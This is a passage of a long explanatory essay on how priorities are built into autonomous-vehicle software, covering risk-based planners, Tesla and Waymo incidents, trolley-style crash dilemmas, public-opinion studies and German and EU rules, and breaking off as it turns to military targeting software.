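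An engineer might increase the weight given to time because test passengers complained that the car was too slow. Like the cut-off for detecting pedestrians, that weight is an ethical choice. Suppose one unit of risk is a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death. Over 20 million encounters like this one, passing close instead of waiting would kill one more cyclist on average and save passengers 400 million seconds, or nearly 13 years in total. At any weight above 0.25, the formula favors passing close. The developer can't avoid the choice by setting the weight to zero, because the formula would then keep the car parked, which is the safest option.

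### A planner built around risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that estimates risks of this kind for everyone near the car. In 2021, the three researchers and their colleagues had argued that the ethics of driving software should focus on risk instead of the trolley problem. A journal published their work on the planner in 2023.

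The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path, it uses a neural network's forecast of other people's movements to calculate the probability of a collision with each of them. It then estimates the harm from a formula that the researchers fitted to American crash records. Much depends on how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. If A and B have masses m_A and m_B and speeds v_A and v_B, and collide at an angle α, the change for A is:

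Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Suppose a 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a cyclist moving at 5 metres a second in the same direction, and the rider and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The formula gives a change in speed of about 4.8 metres a second for the cyclist and 0.24 for the car. The cyclist's change is 20 times as large, and a bicycle has no bodywork to absorb the impact. The researchers therefore fitted separate versions of the harm formula for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, sex and property damage, and declined to rank death against lifelong disability.

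Five principles then guide the choice of path:

- Under the Bayes principle, the planner tries to minimise the average risk across all road users.
- Under the equality principle, it tries to reduce the differences between people's risks.
- Under the maximin principle, it tries to reduce the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely that harm is.
- Under the responsibility principle, it gives somewhat less weight to risks borne by people who helped to create them, for example by breaking a traffic rule.
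- Under the principle of maximum acceptable risk, it rejects any path above a fixed ceiling if a path below the ceiling exists.

The first four principles go into the cost function, along with comfort and progress towards the destination, but the planner applies the ceiling before it adds up any costs. With a ceiling of 3 units per person, the car in the cyclist example would have to wait, however heavily the planner weighs lost time, because A exposes the cyclist to 6 units and B exposes the occupant to 4. Geisslinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would be too risky. If no acceptable path is left, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk.

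The equality principle can lead the planner to put one person at greater risk without making anyone safer, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path gives the occupant a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 3, while another gives both of them 3. The average risk is 2 on the first path and 3 on the second, and the difference between the two people's risks is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. With equal weights, the first path scores 4 and the second scores 3, so the planner picks the second if nothing else differs. To prevent this in this example, the average would need more than twice the weight of equality, but the researchers weighted all the principles equally in their simulations.

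The responsibility principle is meant to deter people who would step in front of a robotic car because they know it will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the software could not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. Their model also does not distinguish a child who breaks a traffic rule from an adult who does, because they excluded age.

Researchers ran an ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Compared with the standard planner, the other two reduced risk for everyone. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk about as low as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users to much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This suggests that protecting people outside the car may add very little to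 the occupant's risk.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured risk with the same model that the ethical planner was trying to minimise, so a low score is partly to be expected. Harm in the simulated accidents is a more independent check, and for people outside the car it was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this partly to errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so the researchers had to leave the responsibility principle for later work.

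A later planner gives some support to the main finding. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a program that can switch between minimising the risk to the car, to another road user or to everyone together. The collective setting reduced total risk the most, with slightly more risk to the car. In the cyclist example too, options A and B are the worst for the two people together and are attractive only because they save time.

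### Preferences that come from training

An inspector can read the weights in these planners, but a trained driving network may contain no specific weight for a cyclist's safety. In reinforcement learning, which trains a network by scoring its actions, the developer sets the priorities through the scoring. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) defines two cost functions for a learned driver. The "selfish" one counts only the risk to the car, while the "ethical" one counts the risk to everyone and penalises large inequalities. A developer can put the finished network in a car without the cost function used to train it, so an inspector who examined only the car would not find that function.

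Other preferences come from recordings of human drivers. Suppose nine out of ten drivers pass the cyclist close and one waits. A network that imitates the most common behaviour will also pass close, as if somebody had decided that saving a second mattered more than a quarter of a unit of risk to the cyclist. Leaving the recordings unchanged is therefore also a decision about how the car treats the cyclist. To get a car that waits, the developer must discard some of the nine recordings, give the patient driver more influence, or add a separate penalty for close passing.

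Developers can also learn from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla now seems to be training its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) to match occupants' personal preferences, after earlier concentrating on making drivers intervene less often, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. FSD chooses speeds and gaps in private cars, although it is a Level 2 system there, so these are not robotic cars in the strict sense. Some owners told the site that they often switch the system off because it drives at the wrong speed. An owner who takes over can give the company a useful signal, but a cyclist who finds the car too close cannot. A developer that relies mainly on occupants' reactions will therefore learn much more about their impatience than about whether the car frightens other people on the road.

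### Tesla's rolling stops and driving styles

Tesla once wrote a preference of this kind into its software as an explicit rule. From October 2020, some cars with a test version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to enable the feature in a profile, the roads had to have limits of 30 mph or less, visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Motor Authority reported that the profile was called "Assertive" and that the alternatives were "Chill" and "Average".

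Drivers gained a few seconds at each junction. The risk fell mainly on any pedestrian or cyclist the car failed to detect, who would have been safer if it had stopped fully. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes, and he may have been right about most junctions. But he assumed that the car would detect everyone, and a compulsory stop is useful partly because drivers sometimes fail to notice people.

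NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable the rolling-stop feature in 53,822 cars. The recall was formally voluntary, but Tesla probably would not have made it without the meetings, since the feature had been in use for 15 months. Because Tesla had written down the conditions for a rolling stop, the two sides could discuss them one by one. If a trained network had learned rolling stops from human drivers, there would have been no list of conditions to discuss.

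Tesla still lets owners choose a driving style, but it has replaced their maximum-speed setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which also affect how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. IT之家 dates the change to 2025, whereas SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* says that Tesla removed a cap on driving above the speed limit in July 2026. Many owners want the speed setting back, but Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has called that setting an "anti-pattern", a software term for a bad design solution. Choosing a profile gives an owner less control than setting a number did, because the profiles can change from one update to the next, and some owners find "Standard" too fast while others find that "Mad Max" sometimes stays below the limit.

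A faster profile may save an occupant time, but the driver pays any fine and people outside the car face extra risk. SlashGear reports that police in Parker stopped a driver in August 2026 for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He blamed FSD, and the police replied that he was still legally responsible. Tesla changed the profiles itself, and the owners who objected have not been able to make it reverse the change.

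Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, reports on a Belgian road-safety group's tests around Brussels. FSD broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and attempted to pass cyclists illegally. Driving through 500 metres of such a zone at 40 km/h saves the car's occupant 15 seconds but gives the car 78 per cent more kinetic energy if it hits someone. Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to fine, may have a similar problem. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes a petition that NHTSA was reviewing in October. It alleges speeding by a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles, but the claim is so far only an allegation.

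### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

The cause was a conflict between two considerate aims, waiting for school buses and not blocking them. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the way and move off to clear the road. No engineer need have decided that a passenger's time mattered more than a child's safety. The feature that avoided blocking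 buses was already in the software, and it produced this behaviour only after engineers changed how the cars made predictions.

When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, passengers gained a little time, while children getting on and off the buses bore the risk. Waymo reported 12 police citations and no collisions. Several things pushed the company to act. Its own monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in October after a media report of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district also documented repeated violations with cameras on its buses. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

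The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. The decision was Waymo's, and the company "refused to cease operations", according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall. Suspending the service for a few hours a day would have removed the danger to the children, though Waymo would have lost business and its passengers some rides. No cost function in the car could weigh that option, because the software could only choose what the car did once it was on the road.

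The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The Waymo had been right to stop, but the assistant had the final decision, so the children's safety depended on that person's answer.

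In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

Waymo also says it does better around school buses than human drivers do, and has pointed out that Austin used to record more than 10,000 human violations a year. Waymo may well be right, but that total covers every driver in the city, and it can't be compared with Waymo's about two dozen violations without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus.

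### Do companies and the public want the same thing?

These cases may exaggerate the conflict. A crash can lead to repairs, lawsuits, lost customers and even the loss of a robotaxi company's permit, as happened to Cruise. Pedestrians, passengers and shareholders all want fewer crashes, so a company that pursues its own interests may also protect everyone else.

Waymo's safety record is good evidence for this view. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated human crash rates from police reports and mileage data, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury-causing collisions between vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower than the human rate, and its rate was not significantly higher for any type of crash. EVwire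 reports that the company has since claimed similar results over 220 million miles up to March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injuries and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury.

A low average injury rate could still hide a greater risk to some people. If human drivers in a city injured 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and the robotic cars that replaced them injured 10 occupants and 30 cyclists, total injuries would fall from 120 to 40 but cycling would become more dangerous. This doesn't seem to be happening with Waymo, whose figures from December 2025 show 86 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists.

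Waymo's cars have had too few crashes causing the worst injuries to show whether children or cyclists have benefited as much as other people. The company's 94 per cent reduction amounts to 45 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 48. Waymo's results also can't be applied to other companies. Tests in the Netherlands found that Tesla's FSD does not reliably detect motorcyclists, according to the trade site newmobility.news, which adds that this matters more in Europe than in America. A good average on American roads would therefore be little evidence about that danger.

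Crash rates also miss conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's encounters with school buses caused no collisions, so they did not affect its injury record. The company had reason to care about them mainly because the school district, the police and the regulator were watching. A supplier of Level 2 software has even less reason to care about speeding, as long as the driver pays the fines.

A comparison with human drivers also depends on when it starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that, according to Waymo, its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the software reacted very well once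 the girl appeared.

But the program had already chosen to drive at 17 mph past a double-parked car with children nearby. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if the car braked evenly, it would have stopped just short of her had it been going about 16 mph. Over half a kilometre, the slower speed would have added four seconds to the passenger's trip. This comparison relies partly on hindsight, since 16 mph would also have been too fast if she had appeared a metre or two closer. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

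## Who should set the priorities when a crash cannot be avoided

In a few crashes, every path the car's software can choose puts someone in danger. Philosophers were arguing about such cases before robotic cars carried paying passengers. They disagree about what the car should do and about whether the passenger, the manufacturer, the public or the legislature has the right to decide.

### The tunnel case

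Jason Millar, a philosopher then teaching robot ethics at Carleton University, described one such crash in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A robotic car is carrying one person along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. The passenger may have no time to use an override, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the car will do.

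Millar argued that the choice of what the car does when a crash cannot be avoided is an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and that reasonable people will decide differently. A very old passenger might always give up her own life to save a child, while most people might prefer the car not to swerve. Millar thinks the question has no correct answer, but a designer who picks one answer for every car treats it as if it did.

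He compared the passenger to a patient. A doctor may know far more than the patient about chemotherapy, but the patient still has the right to accept or refuse it. Imposing treatment on someone is paternalism, and Millar called it "paternalism by design" when a car's designer imposes a moral choice on the passenger. He later described technologies that carry out moral choices as moral proxies, as Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor note in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). A moral proxy makes a moral decision on someone else's behalf, as a relative may do for an unconscious patient. On this view, a designer who programs the car's response to the tunnel case is acting as the passenger's proxy, even though the passenger was able to decide and was not asked.

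Millar thought designers should consult users only about sufficiently serious choices, much as hospitals assume consent to some procedures. In a *Wired* article quoted in Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014), he suggested that the law could treat failure to obtain the user's informed consent to such choices as a kind of product defect.

The medical comparison has a weakness: a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks their own life, but a passenger who tells the car to drive on risks the child's. No hospital would let a patient demand a stranger's heart. The comparison therefore supports letting passengers sacrifice themselves much better than it supports letting them save themselves by endangering the child. After Millar's article appeared, the robotics site polled its readers, and a near majority wanted the passenger to decide, according to Queen's University's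 *The ethics of driverless cars*. These readers had chosen to take part, and the question invited them to imagine themselves in the car, which may have skewed the result.

### A dial for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, legal scholars at the University of Bologna, examined how passengers could decide by using an "ethical knob", which sets how a car ranks its occupants' safety against that of others. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its occupants to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its occupants. In impartial mode, it minimises the number of deaths and breaks ties by a default rule or at random. If only people outside the car are in danger, the setting makes no difference and the car minimises deaths.

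Contissa and colleagues want to involve the passenger partly for legal reasons. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life, and kills a pedestrian as a result, can often plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious and immediate danger. An engineer who programs the car to make the same choice is in no danger, so the defence may not be available. The knob lets the person whose life is at stake choose the setting, but it doesn't quite restore the driver's legal position. A driver who fails to swerve may argue that they only let a death happen, and Contissa and colleagues think that someone who chose the setting in advance cannot make that argument.

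In real crashes the software would have to work with probabilities, so they also describe a knob that turns continuously. It gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and the other person's life the remainder, and the car compares the weighted risks as a cost function would. The table shows the calculations for their examples.

| Weight on passenger / other person | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that driving on kills the other person | Weighted harm: swerve / drive on | The car |
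|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 / 0.36 | swerves |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 / 0.28 | drives on |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 / 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 / 0.05 | drives on |

In the last row, the car spares its passenger a one-in-ten risk by doing something certain to kill someone else. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and they expect insurers to charge more for the selfish settings that remain. But if the law limits the knob's settings, the legislature makes part of the decision that the knob was supposed to give to passengers.

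Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, objects that an adjustable setting may make users solely responsible for the result. The setting looks attractive to manufacturers because they can say that the customer made the hard judgement. However, Contissa and colleagues cite Lin for the point that a manufacturer that offers an illegal setting would be liable alongside the passenger who selects it.

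Many buyers would also find it hard to say what they want. According to Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, Lin himself would not want his car to sacrifice him to save one or two others, but thinks it "plain wrong" for the car to protect him no matter how many people it kills. He would presumably change his mind somewhere between two victims and a hundred, and he would have to choose that number to set the knob. A robotaxi would add further problems, because four passengers may disagree, one of them may be a child, and few people would think carefully about a stranger's life before a ten-minute ride.

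### The manufacturer's choice

Contissa and colleagues expect that if manufacturers choose the setting, competition will push them towards protecting occupants, because occupants choose which car to buy or hire. Christoph von Hugo, who was responsible for driver-assistance and active-safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to confirm this in October 2016. *Car and Driver* quoted him as saying that if a car can definitely save one person, it should save the one inside. Part of his reasoning was that if the car is sacrificed to avoid a group of people, what happens to them afterwards is uncertain, whereas the car has some control over what happens to its occupants.

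Journalists took this to mean that a Mercedes would run over pedestrians to protect its owner. Daimler, the parent company, replied that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh the value of human lives. It added that favouring one person over another would be illegal in Germany, and that its engineers were working to avoid such dilemmas.

Daimler's correction rules out an openly selfish setting but leaves open what the car would do at the tunnel. Suppose the engineers decline to weigh lives and program the car to brake hard in its lane when it cannot avoid a collision. The child dies and the passenger lives, just as under the policy von Hugo seemed to describe. Whatever a manufacturer programs the car to do is a policy, even if the manufacturer didn't choose it for the sake of its customers.

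Lin wanted the industry to try to agree on ethical standards first, and regulators to step in if it was unwilling or unable. A common standard would at least stop companies from competing to offer the car that most favors its own occupants. But pedestrians would have no say in what the companies wrote, and a company whose customers disliked the standard would be tempted to abandon it.

### The case for a compulsory setting

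Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that the state should impose the same setting on everyone. They think personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

Pan (2022) outlines an example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of seminar slides on their article. Two people are in one car and one is in another, each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and the occupants of only one car can survive. If each car puts its own occupants first and the two cars are equally likely to succeed, either one or two people die, with an average of 1.5. If the law requires cars to minimise deaths, exactly one person dies, and each person's chance of dying falls from one in two to one in three.

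The next table shows the same structure across a whole population. The figures are invented and give one person's yearly risk of dying on the road, in deaths per 100,000 people.

| This person's setting | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 2 | 3.5 |
| Selfish | 1.5 | 3 |

If everyone else is impartial, a selfish setting lowers this person's risk from 2 to 1.5. If everyone else is selfish, it lowers the risk from 3.5 to 3. The selfish setting is safer for the individual either way, so everyone who cares only about their own safety chooses it. If everyone does, each person's risk is 3 instead of 2. In a country of 10 million people, that is 300 deaths a year instead of 200. Appeals to conscience would not help much, because a person who trusts everyone else to be impartial still gains by being selfish. A compulsory setting removes the choice,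 at least until owners find a way to alter their cars.

### Do real risks have this shape?

The argument depends on selfish settings making their owners noticeably safer, but there is little evidence that they do. In the simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, the planner that considered everyone kept the car's own risk about as low as the selfish planner did. If a lone selfish owner's risk were 1.99 instead of 1.5, hardly anyone would bother with the selfish setting, especially if the insurer charged extra for it. The simulations had weaknesses, but they are a reason not to assume the 1.5 figure.

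The table's figures also give the choice of setting a large effect, since universal selfishness raises everyone's risk by half. Crash statistics do not record how many deaths depended on a choice between victims. If the true effect is only 1 per cent, universal selfishness produces a risk of 2.02 instead of 2, and a compulsory setting might do more harm than good by putting people off robotic cars. Suppose human-driven cars carry a risk of 10, and each person's risk depends only on the car they use. The compulsory setting then lowers the risk by 0.02 for everyone who accepts it and raises it by about 8 for everyone who keeps driving because of it. The law would increase deaths overall if it deterred more than one in 400 would-be users. With the table's figures, the threshold would be one in eight.

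Another difficulty is that people on the road are not interchangeable. Someone who always walks has no setting to choose and can only be harmed by the settings other people choose. Suppose half the population rides and the other half walks, and everyone's risk is 2 when all cars are impartial. When all cars are selfish, the riders' risk falls to 1.5 and the walkers' rises to 4. The average rises to 2.75, but the riders are better off, so for them this is not a prisoner's dilemma. According to Pan's slides, Gogoll and Müller hold that a compulsory setting is in everybody's considered interest. That is plausible for people who both ride and walk, but for someone who rides nearly everywhere, the better argument for the law is that it is fair to pedestrians.

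People who agree that the law should require impartiality may still disagree about what it means. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule based on John Rawls's idea that institutions should favour the worst-off. Suppose that driving on would give one pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving would give each of three passers-by a 60 per cent chance. A rule that minimises expected deaths makes the car drive on, because that means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8. Leben's rule makes it swerve, because the worst-off person then faces a 60 per cent chance of dying instead of 90. Contissa and colleagues reject that result. They argue that someone who did not know which of the four people they were would want the car to drive on, because their chance of dying would then be 22.5 per cent instead of 45.

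### What the public prefers

The fear that regulation would put buyers off comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), in which Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six surveys of 1,928 American participants. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger when it would save just one pedestrian, which is roughly the choice in the tunnel case.

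Most participants were reluctant to ride in such cars themselves and also disliked the idea of a law requiring them. When the researchers asked how likely people were to buy a robotic car, on a scale from 0 to 100, the median answer was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. The researchers concluded that such a law, though meant to save lives, might cause more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

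If people behaved as they predicted, that drop would far outweigh the benefit of the compulsory setting in the calculation above. But their predictions are weak evidence, because they had just read about the car killing its owner. Waymo's passengers ride without being offered an ethics setting, but this is also weak evidence that people would accept a compulsory one, because no American law requires the car to sacrifice them.

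The largest study of public opinion began as a website, the Moral Machine. Its makers explained in HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* that they wanted to provoke public discussion and learn how people view moral decisions by machines. The site generated crash scenarios at random within set limits. In each one, a car with failed brakes had to kill one of two groups, and the visitor chose which. The groups varied in size, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and some included cats and dogs.

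Edmond Awad and colleagues, including Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, so they would probably have saved the child at the tunnel, but mainly because of her age.

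Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three broad clusters by their preferences. For example, the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the cluster that contained many Asian countries. A manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide whether a car's priorities should change when it crosses a border.

Later studies suggest that the method produced some of these preferences. Visitors had to choose one group or the other. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people treat both groups equally, and most did so for characteristics such as age, sex and status. The Moral Machine also told visitors exactly who would die. In *How should autonomous cars drive?* (2019), Björn Meder and colleagues made the outcomes uncertain and found that many people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake,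 even where swerving would have reduced the expected harm. The website's visitors were also self-selected, and many were young men with a university education.

Some findings hold up better across cultures. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues tested three classic trolley cases. In every country, people were more willing to divert a trolley from five people towards one than to push someone in front of it to save the five, though one person dies in both cases. So even the popular preference for saving more lives depends partly on how they are saved.

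Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a car should do what most people want. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, but nobody takes this as a reason to program cars to hit homeless people. If we reject that preference but accept the one for sparing larger groups, we need a reason from outside the survey. Public opinion still matters to a legislature that wants people to accept its rules. Rahwan says in WHYY's *Would you buy a car that might be programmed to kill you?* that people have to discuss these questions and reach a consensus before driverless cars arrive in large numbers, which would take more than a survey.

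### Germany's rules on unavoidable harm

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such rules into law. In 2016, its transport ministry appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission's 2017 report contains 20 rules, several of them on unavoidable crashes. Under these rules, protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals and property. According to the report, a choice between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances to be standardised or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. In an unavoidable crash, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. This last rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors.

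The commission found it harder to decide how the number of victims should count. It prohibited trading some victims off against others, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

In its report, the commission openly admits an underlying disagreement. In 2006, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating the innocent people on board as instruments for saving others. By that reasoning, a car must not be aimed at one person to save five. But when an engineer writes the program, nobody knows who the one and the five will be. If the program lowers everyone's risk equally, even the eventual victim had a reason to want it beforehand, as in the example of the three people in two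 cars. The commission gave this argument some weight but refused to say that anyone has a duty to be sacrificed for others.

The German legislature adopted only part of this. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority.
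- If harm to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, it must not weigh people further by their personal characteristics.

The act neither prohibits weighing one life against five nor requires the car to save the five, so manufacturers still have room to decide. A 2022 decree covers another case the act left open, in which the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's. The car must then not put its occupants' protection above that of the others. This is known as the "Mercedes rule", after von Hugo's remark.

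In the tunnel case, these rules stop the car from favouring the child because she is young or the passenger because he is inside. They don't determine whom the car should save when one life is at risk on each side. The commission's rule about uninvolved people might favour the child, since the passenger brought the car onto the road. But a child who runs into traffic is arguably involved, and the legislature left that rule out anyway.

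The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles are similar. As adopted in 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. It also requires the car's strategy for avoiding crashes to account for how vulnerable road users are. A car may therefore be programmed to allow for a cyclist's lack of physical protection, but apparently not for the cyclist's age.

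Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) points out in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that the law already settles in advance who may die when it regulates how donated organs are allocated and when police may use lethal force, though some people find it shocking that a legislature should do so. Crash rules differ from these examples because they may direct harm at someone who has done nothing wrong, whereas organ rules decide whom to rescue and police rules mostly concern people who are threatening others. Still, the examples show that leaving such decisions to private companies would be unusual.

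*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues on both utilitarian and duty-based grounds that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or compulsory. It describes such settings as a bridge that most people "will never seriously intend to cross". But a car without a setting still follows a policy, which somebody has to decide to adopt. If the car brakes in its lane, it kills the child at the tunnel, and in general it kills whoever is in front. The advantage of this policy over the others is that pedestrians and other drivers can predict it.

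### Are these the wrong cases to discuss?

Many specialists think the debate gives too much attention to an unrealistic kind of crash. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), identify three differences between programming a car and the trolley problem. Many people can spend years on a car's program and consider whatever they like, while one person at a trolley switch has to act at once on a few facts. The trolley problem also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which designers of real cars can't ignore. And its victims are certain to die, whereas a car's software has to rely on uncertain estimates.

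In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Noah Goodall argues that, because of the uncertainty, engineers should treat the ethics of driving as the management of many small risks, as other safety engineers do.

Johannes Himmelreich adds, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), that the assumptions behind such cases conflict, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose exactly whom it hits. He also thinks these cases invite a personal moral answer to the political question of how people who disagree about morality should share the roads. He would rather discuss how a car approaches a crossing with poor visibility, because every car in a fleet does that every day.

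Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a similar view from a researcher who thinks the existing social contract of driving essentially solves the trolley problem. If cars keep to the duties that drivers already owe one another, the software may rarely have to compare victims. Those duties are clearer about not swerving into a cyclist who is obeying the rules than about whether a car must hit a wall, putting its passenger at risk, to save a child who is breaking them.

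Geoff Keeling defends the use of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He accepts that cars will seldom or never meet a real one, but argues that the cases are still relevant. A thought experiment holds most things constant so that we can see whether one factor matters morally, much as a laboratory experiment isolates a single cause. We can then apply what we learn to messier situations. In his view, we need this even when outcomes are uncertain, because a program that compares a risk to one person with a risk to another must still weigh each person's death by how much it should count.

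A more realistic version of the tunnel case can test this. Suppose the car has had time to brake hard. To use invented figures, staying in its lane now carries a 10 per cent chance of killing the child, while steering into the wall carries a 2 per cent chance of killing the passenger, who has airbags and a seat belt. A car programmed to weigh both lives equally would steer into the wall. It would stay in its lane only if it were programmed to give the passenger's life more than five times the weight of the child's. Keeling is therefore right that the old question remains, because the software still needs a ratio between the two lives even when neither death is certain.

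The critics are also right that in this example, as with the Waymo in Santa Monica, a slower approach might have let the car stop in time, making a ratio unnecessary. The result depends on the two percentages as well. If the developer's crash model put the passenger's risk at 12 per cent instead of 2, a car that weighted both lives equally would stay in its lane and endanger the child. A legislature can require every car to count lives equally, but it will usually have to rely on the developer for the risk estimates.

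## How military priorities are written into targeting software

Driving software penalises harm to anyone. People disagree about how heavily to weight different harms, but no developer wants the software to reward hitting somebody. An army uses targeting software to harm some people and spare others, so the software first has to sort them. This makes mistakes in perception more dangerous. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for cardboard does too little to avoid her, but a weapon that mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army lorry steers towards it.

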